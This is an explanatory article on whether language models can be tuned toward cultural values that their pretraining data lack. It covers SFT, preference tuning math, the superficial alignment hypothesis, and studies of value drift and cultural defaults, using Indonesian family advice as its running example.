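# Cultural and Linguistic Coverage in Alignment Data: Can a Model Be Aligned to Values Its Training Data Lack?

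## What does it mean for a value to be absent from a model's training data?

Cultural alignment means trying to make a language model's answers fit the values of the people who use it, whatever society they live in. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Most of the text it learns from is in English, a few other languages have sizeable shares, and the rest have very little. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers disagree about how far this further training can make up for the imbalance between languages. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, state their position in the subtitle of *The Culture Funnel*: "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data".

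Whether that is right depends on what "isn't in the data" means. In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, describes a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in faultless Indonesian, advised him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin objects that Indonesian social life tends to give more weight to consensus and family harmony. One anecdote proves little, but something does seem to be missing from that answer, and it could have been lost at several points.

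### How a model gets its data

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a huge corpus, mostly web pages, and trains the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), adjusting its weights after each error. Nobody marks the text as good or bad advice. The resulting base model will continue a sermon or a forum quarrel with equal fluency.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to imitate responses that people or other models have written to a set of prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on different text. If an SFT set includes a request for help with a family dispute, the response reflects its writer's judgment of what good advice is.

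Preference tuning works from comparisons. A person, or another model acting as judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. On one route the developer then trains a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, fitted so that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the judge prefers $a$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected response, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. On both routes, the judges' values are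 the ones that the model learns to satisfy.

Safety tuning differs from these stages more in content than in method. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals or careful answers, and add harmless requests that sound dangerous so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. They commonly mix these examples into the SFT and preference sets. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the stages for a current open model in much the same order: pretraining, a "midtraining" phase, an extension to long documents, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

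Among the public datasets that Sahu and colleagues examined, the pretraining corpus CulturaX holds 7.18 billion web documents, the SFT set Dolci Instruct holds 2.15 million examples, and the preference set UltraFeedback holds about 64,000. CulturaX has more than 3,000 documents for every example in Dolci Instruct and more than 100,000 for every item in UltraFeedback.

### Language, culture and value

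Many societies can share a language, and text in that language may describe some of them far more than others. Sahu and colleagues tagged a sample of the multilingual dataset CulturaX for cultural content and for the place each document describes. Of the Spanish-language cultural documents they could link to a place, 31.5% describe Spain, 13.5% Mexico and 12.5% Argentina, although most Spanish speakers live in the Americas. Of those in Arabic, 18.7% describe Egypt, the largest share, and 5.7% describe Morocco. A model could therefore be trained on a great deal of Arabic text that includes very little about Moroccan family life.

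The language of a prompt also doesn't show which place the prompt is about. A question in Spanish about the speed limit has different answers in Madrid and Lima. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, tests which place a model assumes, using 2,156 questions of this kind in 12 languages, on topics such as laws, dates and measurements.

The language of a prompt does affect the values in a model's answer, which complicates Barkin's picture of one worldview that stays the same in every translation. According to *Multilingualism is a blind spot in AI systems*, from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, responses were more economically progressive in Dutch and more centre-conservative in English, and the prompt's language mattered more than a nationality assigned to the model. Search Engine Journal's *Lost In Translation* describes a study of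 just under 310,000 conversations in 20 languages, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Claude's answers leaned toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and toward rigor in English and Russian. These shifts don't by themselves show that the answers fit their readers' values. Warmer answers in Arabic may suit a reader in Cairo, or they may only echo the tone of Arabic text online.

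A culture's boundaries are harder to define than a language's. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, reviewed 20 benchmarks and listed treating countries as cultures among the recurring faults. Indonesia, for example, has hundreds of ethnic groups. A Batak lawyer in Jakarta and a Javanese farmer may disagree about what a son owes his father, so "Indonesian values" can only be shorthand for tendencies.

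A value is a standard for ranking what matters, such as placing family harmony above personal choice. It is more general than a norm, which prescribes conduct. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Thailand in which a colleague presents a plan full of errors. The value is that one should avoid offending others. The norm is that one should not criticise directly, and the resulting act is to point out the errors indirectly.

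AlKhamissi and colleagues sort the ways benchmarks treat culture into four categories, and Sahu and colleagues use the same categories to tag training data. The examples come from their dataset and tagging instructions.

| Culture as | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions and symbols | A question, in Swahili, about who publishes the Japanese literary magazine *Gunzo* |
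| Preference | Moral, social and political attitudes | A British user who hated the Brexit vote asks what the model thinks |
| Dynamics | Conduct in a particular situation | A guest asks what gift would suit a wedding in Egypt |
| Bias | Stereotypes about groups | Two women with ethnically marked names come to a courthouse; which of them abstains from drugs? |

The categories of knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias overlap. AlKhamissi and colleagues use NormAd, a benchmark of everyday etiquette, as an example of preference, while Sahu and colleagues use it as an example of dynamics. A family dispute in Indonesia can involve all four categories. Explaining *gotong royong*, the tradition of communal mutual help, takes knowledge. Whether a grown child should defer to a parent is a matter of preference, and how to raise a grievance with an uncle without shaming him is a matter of dynamics.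 Assuming that an Indonesian father must be a tyrant would be bias. The values at issue here are mostly matters of preference and dynamics, so a model that does well on questions about festivals and food may still give poor family advice.

### Knowing a value, reasoning by it, acting on it

Saying that a model "has" a value is also ambiguous. The model may be able to report, when asked, that many Indonesians prize family harmony. It may be able to work out what advice follows from that value. Or it may tend to act on the value even when the prompt mentions neither Indonesia nor harmony. A model's default values are the ones it expresses when the prompt names no country, culture or viewpoint.

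Barkin found that models could describe a value without applying it. His example was *malu*, a word translators usually render as "shame". Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini acknowledged this social side when Barkin asked them to define the word, but when a scenario merely used it, all three treated malu as a private emotion. One representative answer recommended self-reflection and confidence-building. The University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, leaves the correct definitions out of its summary of the study, which wrongly suggests that the models simply lacked the knowledge. Barkin's article gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often they failed to apply it.

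CultureLens, a benchmark by Arif and colleagues, contains 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented norm is to set it aside and open it later. The study tested three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) on each scenario twice, once as a choice between two options and once as a request for open-ended advice. Two judge models then compared the advice with the norm. When the prompt named the country, the models chose the documented behaviour in 76 to 87% of cases, but their advice matched it in only 58 to 75%.

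Arif and colleagues take this as a sign that multiple-choice tests overstate open-ended behaviour. Much of the gap may come from the format, though, because blind guessing between two options already earns 50%. Correcting for guessing (doubling the score and subtracting 100) lowers the three models' choice results to 51, 67 and 75%, close to their 58, 63 and 75% in free writing. The correction is rough, since a model that does not know a norm may lean toward a familiar answer instead of guessing at random. When the prompt states a value but no country, two of the models still show a gap after the correction. Gemma's corrected choice score is 88%, while only 61% of its free advice fits the norm; for Qwen the figures are 87 and 75%. Both models can recognise what follows from a value more often than they come up with it.

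The evidence on defaults is stronger because it compares similar cases. When the prompt named no country, free-form advice was 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to fit the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than those of other countries. When the prompt named the country, the gap fell to between 7 and 9 points.

A correct verdict does not show that the model reasoned from the local value. In one case in *CultureForest* (2026), a model correctly called a behaviour inappropriate, but it relied on general business ethics rather than the cultural norm in its prompt. Similarly, advice to stay calm with one's brother could come from Indonesian manners or from an American self-help book.

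### Four kinds of absence

If the advice to Barkin's friend did lack an Indonesian value, that value may never have been written down. A family may simply know which aunt carries messages between two brothers, or how long a silence may last before somebody has to break it, and may discuss these things in Javanese or Minangkabau rather than Indonesian. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) points out that web scraping leaves out people with little or no internet access, which it puts at 37% of the world's population, as well as communities for which producing written text is a major challenge. Reweighting a corpus can't supply their unwritten knowledge until somebody records it.

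A value may also be missing because the text that expresses it is rare or was filtered out. Indonesians write about their families online, but far more of the training text is in English. Barkin puts the English share at about 89.7% for Meta's LLaMA 2, and says that all other languages together made up only about 5% for LLaMA 3. Developers also filter their web crawls before training, which may remove chatty posts in mixed dialect where people complain about their in-laws.

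A corpus can also contain a value only as outsiders describe it. Mihalcea and colleagues illustrate this with a vignette about an 11-year-old Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models. The system suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because he played a significant role in Romanian history. That claim about his historical importance is true, but it doesn't help the boy find a role model. Travel guides and business-etiquette courses could similarly teach a model that Indonesians value harmony. This might help a visitor, but it offers little to an Indonesian daughter deciding whether to give way to her parents again.

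In the remaining case, the model has learned the value but does not express it by default. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues call this the "explicit-implicit localization gap" in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*: models often give English-centric answers in other languages, but localise much better when the prompt states the cultural context. The value need not be absent from the pretraining data, but a user cannot tell whether it is missing there or only from the model's behaviour.

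A second prompt can help to tell these cases apart. Barkin's friend could have added that his family lives in Yogyakarta. If the model then suggested mediation by older relatives, it had the material and its default had hidden it. If it instead added a paragraph about how Indonesians value harmony and repeated its advice about boundaries, the material was probably thin or second-hand. The added line should name the place and not the value, because models tend to follow whatever norm a prompt states. When Arif and colleagues named the country but gave a false norm for it, the share of fitting answers fell to between 16 and 43%, lower than when the prompt gave no cultural information. Barkin's results on malu look like a hidden default. Nobody has reported trying the second prompt on the family dispute, so we don't yet know which case it is.

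### Three versions of the claim

Mihalcea and colleagues distinguish "knowledge bias", which comes from pretraining data, from "alignment bias", which comes from later tuning. The phrase "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data" does not separate the two, and it can mean three claims of very different strength.

The strict claim is that no tuning can give a model a value that its pretraining corpus lacks, so a single clean counterexample would refute it. For example, it implies that no amount of tuning could teach a model the unwritten rules of an Indonesian family quarrel if the corpus lacked them. The claim is most naturally supported by the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make this hypothesis precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis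 via Task Complexity*.

One claim is that the less a value appears in the pretraining data, the more data or training it takes to instil that value later. This would matter most for values that are rare in the corpus or that only outsiders describe there. To test the claim, researchers would need to vary the pretraining data and measure how much tuning a model then needs to learn a value as well as a model pretrained on more examples of it.

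The pipeline claim is that post-training data, as developers now assemble them, contain too little cultural content to keep or teach most cultures' values. This could be true even if the strict claim is false, because a model might be pretrained on thousands of Indonesian family stories and then tuned on almost none. Despite the subtitle, this is the claim that Sahu and colleagues' evidence addresses. Their audit found that the share of cultural content drops after pretraining. They concede that they do not know how much cultural data alignment requires, or how much of what a model learned in pretraining the later stages overwrite.

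## Why would tuning be unable to add a value that pretraining lacks?

Suppose that a base model, asked in Indonesian about a family quarrel, almost never suggests that an older relative mediate, and a developer wants the tuned model to suggest it where it fits. The argument that tuning can't do this has two premises. One is the empirical claim that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mostly changes how they present it. The other is mathematical. Preference tuning multiplies the probabilities that the starting model gives to its responses, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Each premise is partly right. Together they support the claim that missing values are hard to add, which is much weaker than the claim that tuning can't add them.

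### Does tuning only teach style?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its usual wording. It holds that a model gains what it knows and can do "almost entirely" in pretraining, and that alignment then shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to adopt when it talks to people. A subdistribution of formats is, roughly, a style of writing. A base model can write in many styles, and on this view tuning selects the style of a helpful assistant, so a small set of examples should be enough.

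Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also beat a copy of LLaMA 65B tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues collected the other systems' answers in April 2023, so the comparison is out of date, but people still cite the hypothesis.

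The LIMA paper's hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining extends naturally to values. One of LIMA's published answers gives parenting advice. A thousand examples, many about programming or cooking, can't have taught the model much about raising children, so its assumptions about parents and children presumably came from pretraining. By the same reasoning, respect for an uncle's role in settling quarrels would have to come from pretraining too.

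But the crowd workers only judged which answer was better overall, and such judgments can miss a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. On test problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. A judge that overlooks maths errors in a well-presented answer could also overlook advice that would embarrass an Indonesian family.

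Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked for the surface changes inside the network. Most of a language model's layers turn text into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in a Llama 2 base model except the final layer, and trained that layer to imitate the tuned chat version. Any chat behavior it learned to imitate had to come from a change in word choice, because the layers that process the prompt stayed the same.

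The final layer alone reproduced all of the chat model's improvement in safety and toxicity, and on average 78% of its improvement in truthfulness and 58% in maths. In one example, the patched model copied the chat model's orderly steps through a bakery bill but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. So refusing harmful requests seems to need only a shallow change, while arithmetic needs a deeper one. Family advice is probably more like arithmetic, since it depends on working out who has offended whom, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any cultural task.

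Chen and colleagues' results also count against the idea that a thousand general examples are enough for alignment. LIMA's training set includes 13 refusals or partial refusals, and Zhou and colleagues reported that the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When Chen and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA's data, its score for harmful answers worsened from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for the chat model.

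### Learning things after pretraining

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning data, up to 10,000 examples, for models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Accuracy $P$ in maths, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. In the two tasks where they sorted the errors by type, maths and multi-step questions, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples while reasoning mistakes went on falling. The superficial alignment hypothesis describes the formatting well and leaves out the rest.

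A better test of the strict claim is whether tuning can add something that the pretraining data could not have contained. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data end. One was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They tuned the model on a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most streamed song, with a response that gave the event and the answer. Then they asked a second question that needed one more step, such as who that artist's father is. They did this with the base model and with a copy that had first been trained on multi-step questions about older facts.

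| Llama-3 8B | Direct question, before → after | Two-step question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% → 65% | 12% → 37% |
| After multi-step practice | 32% → 81% | 27% → 55% |

The scores on direct questions mostly reflect memorisation, because the model trained on those questions. For the two-step questions, the model had to combine a new fact with something it knew from pretraining, because nothing in the new training examples was meant to supply the second step. It did this often enough to show that a model can gain knowledge after pretraining. But models still invented details about the events, and training on the events as plain text, without questions, raised the base model's two-step score only to 16%.

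How much these results weaken the hypothesis depends on its wording. Raghavendra and colleagues restate it as the claim that models learn their knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", which allows for a hundred news items learned later. The strict claim allows no exceptions, so these results would refute it if it were about facts.

Values are harder to add than facts of this kind. One sentence can state who topped a chart, but deference to elders shows up in thousands of situations that no training set will list. The two-step question is closer to applying a value in such situations, and the base model's fall from 65% to 37% resembles Barkin's finding that chatbots could define *malu* and then fail to apply it. Practice on older, unrelated facts raised the two-step score to 55%, so a model may need only general practice in drawing consequences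 to make better use of a new value, though the experiment didn't include any values.

### Preference tuning multiplies what is already there

The mathematical premise concerns the stage at which judges' values enter. Take one prompt $x$, and write $\pi_0(y|x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$. Preference tuning looks for new probabilities $\pi(y|x)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the standard objective, which for a single prompt is to maximise

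$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the starting model and is zero if it hasn't moved. The weight $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given move. In practice the starting model has usually been through SFT, but we assume here that it is the bare base model, since that is the case most favorable to the strict claim.

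The best possible $\pi$ takes a few lines to find. Move the reward inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator don't add up to one, so divide each by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, to get a proper set of probabilities $\pi^*$. The objective is then $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Tuning can't change $Z(x)$, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$:

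$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal tuned probability is the starting probability, $\pi_0$, times an exponential of the reward, rescaled. If $\pi_0$ is zero, the product is zero however much the judges like the response, and this is the mathematical support for the strict claim. Conventions for $\beta$ differ. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses $e^{\beta r}$, so a larger $\beta$ there means a weaker penalty.

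For responses that are merely rare, sort all possible answers into those that suggest a mediator, with total starting probability $p$, and those that don't. Let every answer in the first group earn $\Delta$ more reward than every answer in the second. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a mediator by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$:

$$\text{tuned odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Half of the tuned model's answers suggest a mediator when these odds equal one, which requires a lead of $\Delta=\beta\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. For each lead, the table also gives the probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ that a judge prefers the answer with the lead.

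| Starting probability | Reward lead needed | Preference rate if β = 0.1 | Preference rate if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 4.6β | 61% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | about 13.8β | 80% | 99.9999% |

The second kind of answer is ten thousand times rarer than the first but needs only three times the lead. With a light penalty, if four in five Indonesian judges preferred the mediator, the ideal tuned model would suggest one about half the time, even though the base model did so only once in a million answers. With a heavy penalty, the judges would have to be nearly unanimous for the same result.

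### What training never sees

The formula gives the best possible end point, but training may not reach it. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model generates, so it can't reinforce a kind of response that never comes up.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent samples as $1-(1-s)^n$, where $s$ is the probability of success on each. If a developer draws 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, or 160,000 in all, an answer type with probability 1 in 100 will appear about 1,600 times. One with probability 1 in a million has only about a 15% chance of appearing at all. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million responses, or 187,000 prompts at 16 responses each, and a single appearance might not teach the model much.

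The reward model can have the same gap. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of responses that the SFT model generated. If none of those responses suggests a mediator, the reward model's score for that advice has to be extrapolated from comparisons of other responses. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the model being tuned close to the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate. The lead of 13.8β in the table may therefore not exist, even if every judge would have approved of the advice.

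Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from maths and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, using up to 16,384 responses per question. One tuned model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Tuning still made the model much more reliable on some tasks. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each.

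*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to make correct answers that start out unlikely even less likely, because it reinforces whichever wrong answer the model rates most probable. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which training keeps favouring the right step only if the base model already picks it often enough, and otherwise makes it less likely.

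Some evidence suggests that training can add abilities a model lacked. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all eight of its initial attempts, and about 65% of them had been solved at some point by the end of training. Eight failures are weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, though, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail eight times running in 43% of cases. Repeated checks during training also give it many more chances to succeed by luck. But the average score on these problems rose to about 49%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

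Values may be easier to reach this way than proofs, because advice can improve by degrees, while a maths answer is either right or wrong. A model that never mentions an uncle may sometimes write "talk to someone you both trust". If judges reward that, the next round of samples will be a little closer to suggesting mediation. The formula also treats every response as a separate entry in a list, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so making one piece of advice more likely tends to make similar advice more likely too. These are reasons to expect less trouble than Wu and colleagues found in maths, but they assume that the reward model scores the better advice higher, which is far from certain if its judges came from somewhere else.

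### Where the strict claim fails

The argument from multiplication needs a starting probability of exactly zero, and language models don't produce one. The last step in the network is a softmax, which exponentiates the score of every token and divides by the total. Exponentials are always positive. As Wu and colleagues point out, every finite response that the generation rules allow therefore has some probability, however small. (Developers often discard the least likely tokens when they sample, which can bring the chance back to zero for that run. This is a setting they can change, and it leaves the model's own probabilities alone.)

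Very small probabilities remain a serious obstacle for any method that relies on the model to produce the right response. With SFT, however, a developer can pay people in Yogyakarta to write advice about family disputes and train the model on what they write, including text that the model would not have produced in a million attempts. The loss on a target response $y^*$ is $-\log\pi(y^*|x)$, which grows as the target becomes less likely. Dierking and colleagues note that, for an unrestricted model, SFT has its optimum where the target response has probability one, a result that does not depend on the starting probability.

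Wu and colleagues' comparison of the two methods fits this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same maths problems, once with SFT and once with a reinforcement-learning method called DAPO, and counted the questions each version solved at least once in 256 attempts. SFT matched or raised the starting model's total on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On one of them, Minerva, DAPO solved more questions than SFT on a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but fewer with 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%).

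Preference tuning can also use human writing. DPO trains on stored pairs of responses, and the calculation is the same whether a model or a person wrote them. DPO's ideal solution still depends on the starting probability, but that probability matters less when judges agree. If every judge prefers the mediator, no finite reward lead is large enough to match their verdicts, and further training can keep raising the odds. For a public preference dataset whose SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues describe first training the starting model on the preferred responses, which raises $\pi_0$ for those responses before preference tuning begins.

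Tuning can reverse a model's leanings. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one end of cultural dimensions such as individualism and collectivism, and the models then favored that end on new questions, even where they had first leaned the other way. But pretraining had presumably covered both ends, so the result leaves open whether tuning can add a value that pretraining lacks.

A defender of the strict claim could still argue that tuning may not generalise. The writers in Yogyakarta might teach the model a few thousand good answers, but the model might never apply the value behind them to a quarrel that none of the writers thought of. That would be a real limit, but the multiplication formula gives no reason to expect it, and Raghavendra and colleagues' two-step questions are some evidence against it. Experiments that remove content from pretraining and then try to teach it back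 test this directly.

### Measuring absence in bits

So far "absent" has meant anything from a probability of zero to one in a million. Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a way to quantify it using the length of computer programs. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at performance level $\delta$, written $C(T_\delta)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$ on average. For grade-school maths at 90% accuracy, this program would presumably be very long because it must handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic.

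Now let the program use a trained model's weights, $\theta$, free of charge. The shortest program may become much shorter, perhaps just a prompt with a few worked examples. Its length is $C(T_\delta|\theta)$, and the saving is what the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta|\theta)$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many complex tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cutoff for "short" and instead report the trade-off between program length and performance.

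No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so they build working programs and measure their lengths, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Some of the programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model when they run, and some store a small set of extra weights. Prompts did best at the shortest lengths, training examples in the middle range, and extra weights at the longest.

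The programs can be very short. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the three pretrained models tested initially got between 2.6% and 29.6% of answers right. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Instruction following took longer programs, and all three models reached their best results at a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

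The definition also explains how Zhou's group and Raghavendra's could both be right. Olmo3 32B reaches 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of one small image file, and much longer programs hardly improve on that. Because later gains may require far longer programs than the early ones, whether tuning looks superficial depends on the $\delta$ one chooses.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, no program that they built got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best result was 67.6%. But after pretraining, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had shortened the program needed to reach the good performance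 that pretraining had made possible. This may be partly because both models' post-training included training data for these same tests.

The definition allows a program to ignore the model's weights, so $C(T_\delta|\theta)$ can never be much larger than $C(T_\delta)$. If any program can give good advice on Indonesian family disputes, then a finite number of bits will get a given model to do it. A value is wholly absent when the weights save no bits, so that $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ is about zero and the developer has to supply all the information. When a value is thinly covered, the weights save some of the bits. Tuning would be strictly unable to add a missing value only if the number of bits needed were infinite, so the claim that holds is the weaker one, that missing values take more information to add. That may still be more information than anyone can supply, especially in a language with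 few people available to write examples.

When a program stores a training example, it uses the model itself to compress the text, so text that is less probable under the model takes more bits to store. A text with probability $q$ takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 6.6 bits at 1 in 100 and 19.9 at 1 in a million. These are the 4.6 and 13.8 from the reward table, converted to bits.

To apply this to Barkin's friend, a researcher would collect questions about family disputes as Indonesians ask them, have a panel from a specified community score the advice, and look for the shortest program that satisfies the panel 80% of the time. Comparing the result with the same measurement for American families would be suggestive but not conclusive, because one task might be harder than the other. Correcting for that requires $C(T_\delta)$, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they cannot estimate.

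Comparing two models on the same task gets around the problem. Let $\theta_1$ be a model pretrained with Indonesian writing about families and $\theta_2$ one pretrained without it. Then $C(T_\delta)$ cancels:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta_1)-I(T_\delta;\theta_2)=C(T_\delta|\theta_2)-C(T_\delta|\theta_1)$$

The right-hand side is the extra tuning, in bits, needed because the text is missing. It would still be an estimate, because each length is only an upper limit. Vergara-Browne, Zhou, Raghavendra, Chen and their respective colleagues haven't tried this with a cultural value. The translation result covers only English to French, two languages with a great deal of text online, although its test set, FLORES-200, also includes Javanese.

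## Which stage of training sets the values a model expresses?

The model that advised Barkin's friend had been through pretraining, SFT and preference tuning, and its advice about boundaries could have come from any of these stages. If it came from SFT, a developer might change it with a few thousand better examples. If it came from pretraining, those examples might change some answers but leave the underlying tendency in place. Experiments that follow models through training suggest that SFT quickly sets the answers to questions its examples cover, while tendencies from pretraining persist on other questions.

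### How fast SFT changes a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3, and asked each one the same 550 questions at intervals. The questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, and cover 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, climate change and family. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

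At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then read each answer $y$ to a question $x$ on topic $T$ and gave a probability $p(s|x,y,T)$ to each possible stance $s$: support, neutral or oppose. The average over questions and answers is the model's value on that topic at training step $t$:

$$v_t(T)_s=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[p(s|x,y,T)\big]$$

The drift magnitude between steps $t$ and $t'$ is $v_{t'}(T)_s-v_t(T)_s$. If support for immigration averages 0.30 before SFT and 0.45 afterwards, the drift magnitude is 0.15. The drift time is the fraction of a training stage that passes before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 92% of them.

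Bhatia and colleagues compared two SFT datasets that were not built to teach values. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, which records real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and about 47,000 examples from Alpaca, which consists of tasks and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. After SFT on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration were more neutral by 0.38, and most of that change came within the first 9% of training, or about 540 steps. The shift may have been even faster, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps. After SFT on Alpaca, the same base model was more neutral by only 0.01, but its support for immigration had risen by 0.15.

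The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. Among the examples that resembled the 550 questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. But in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% refused to take a position and 38% gave balanced answers. Some of the 0.38 therefore probably comes from the model learning to decline the question, the kind of change that Chen and colleagues could reproduce by retraining a model's final layer. A model that has learned to decline questions about immigration policy may still favour one side when a user asks for practical advice.

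### What preference tuning adds

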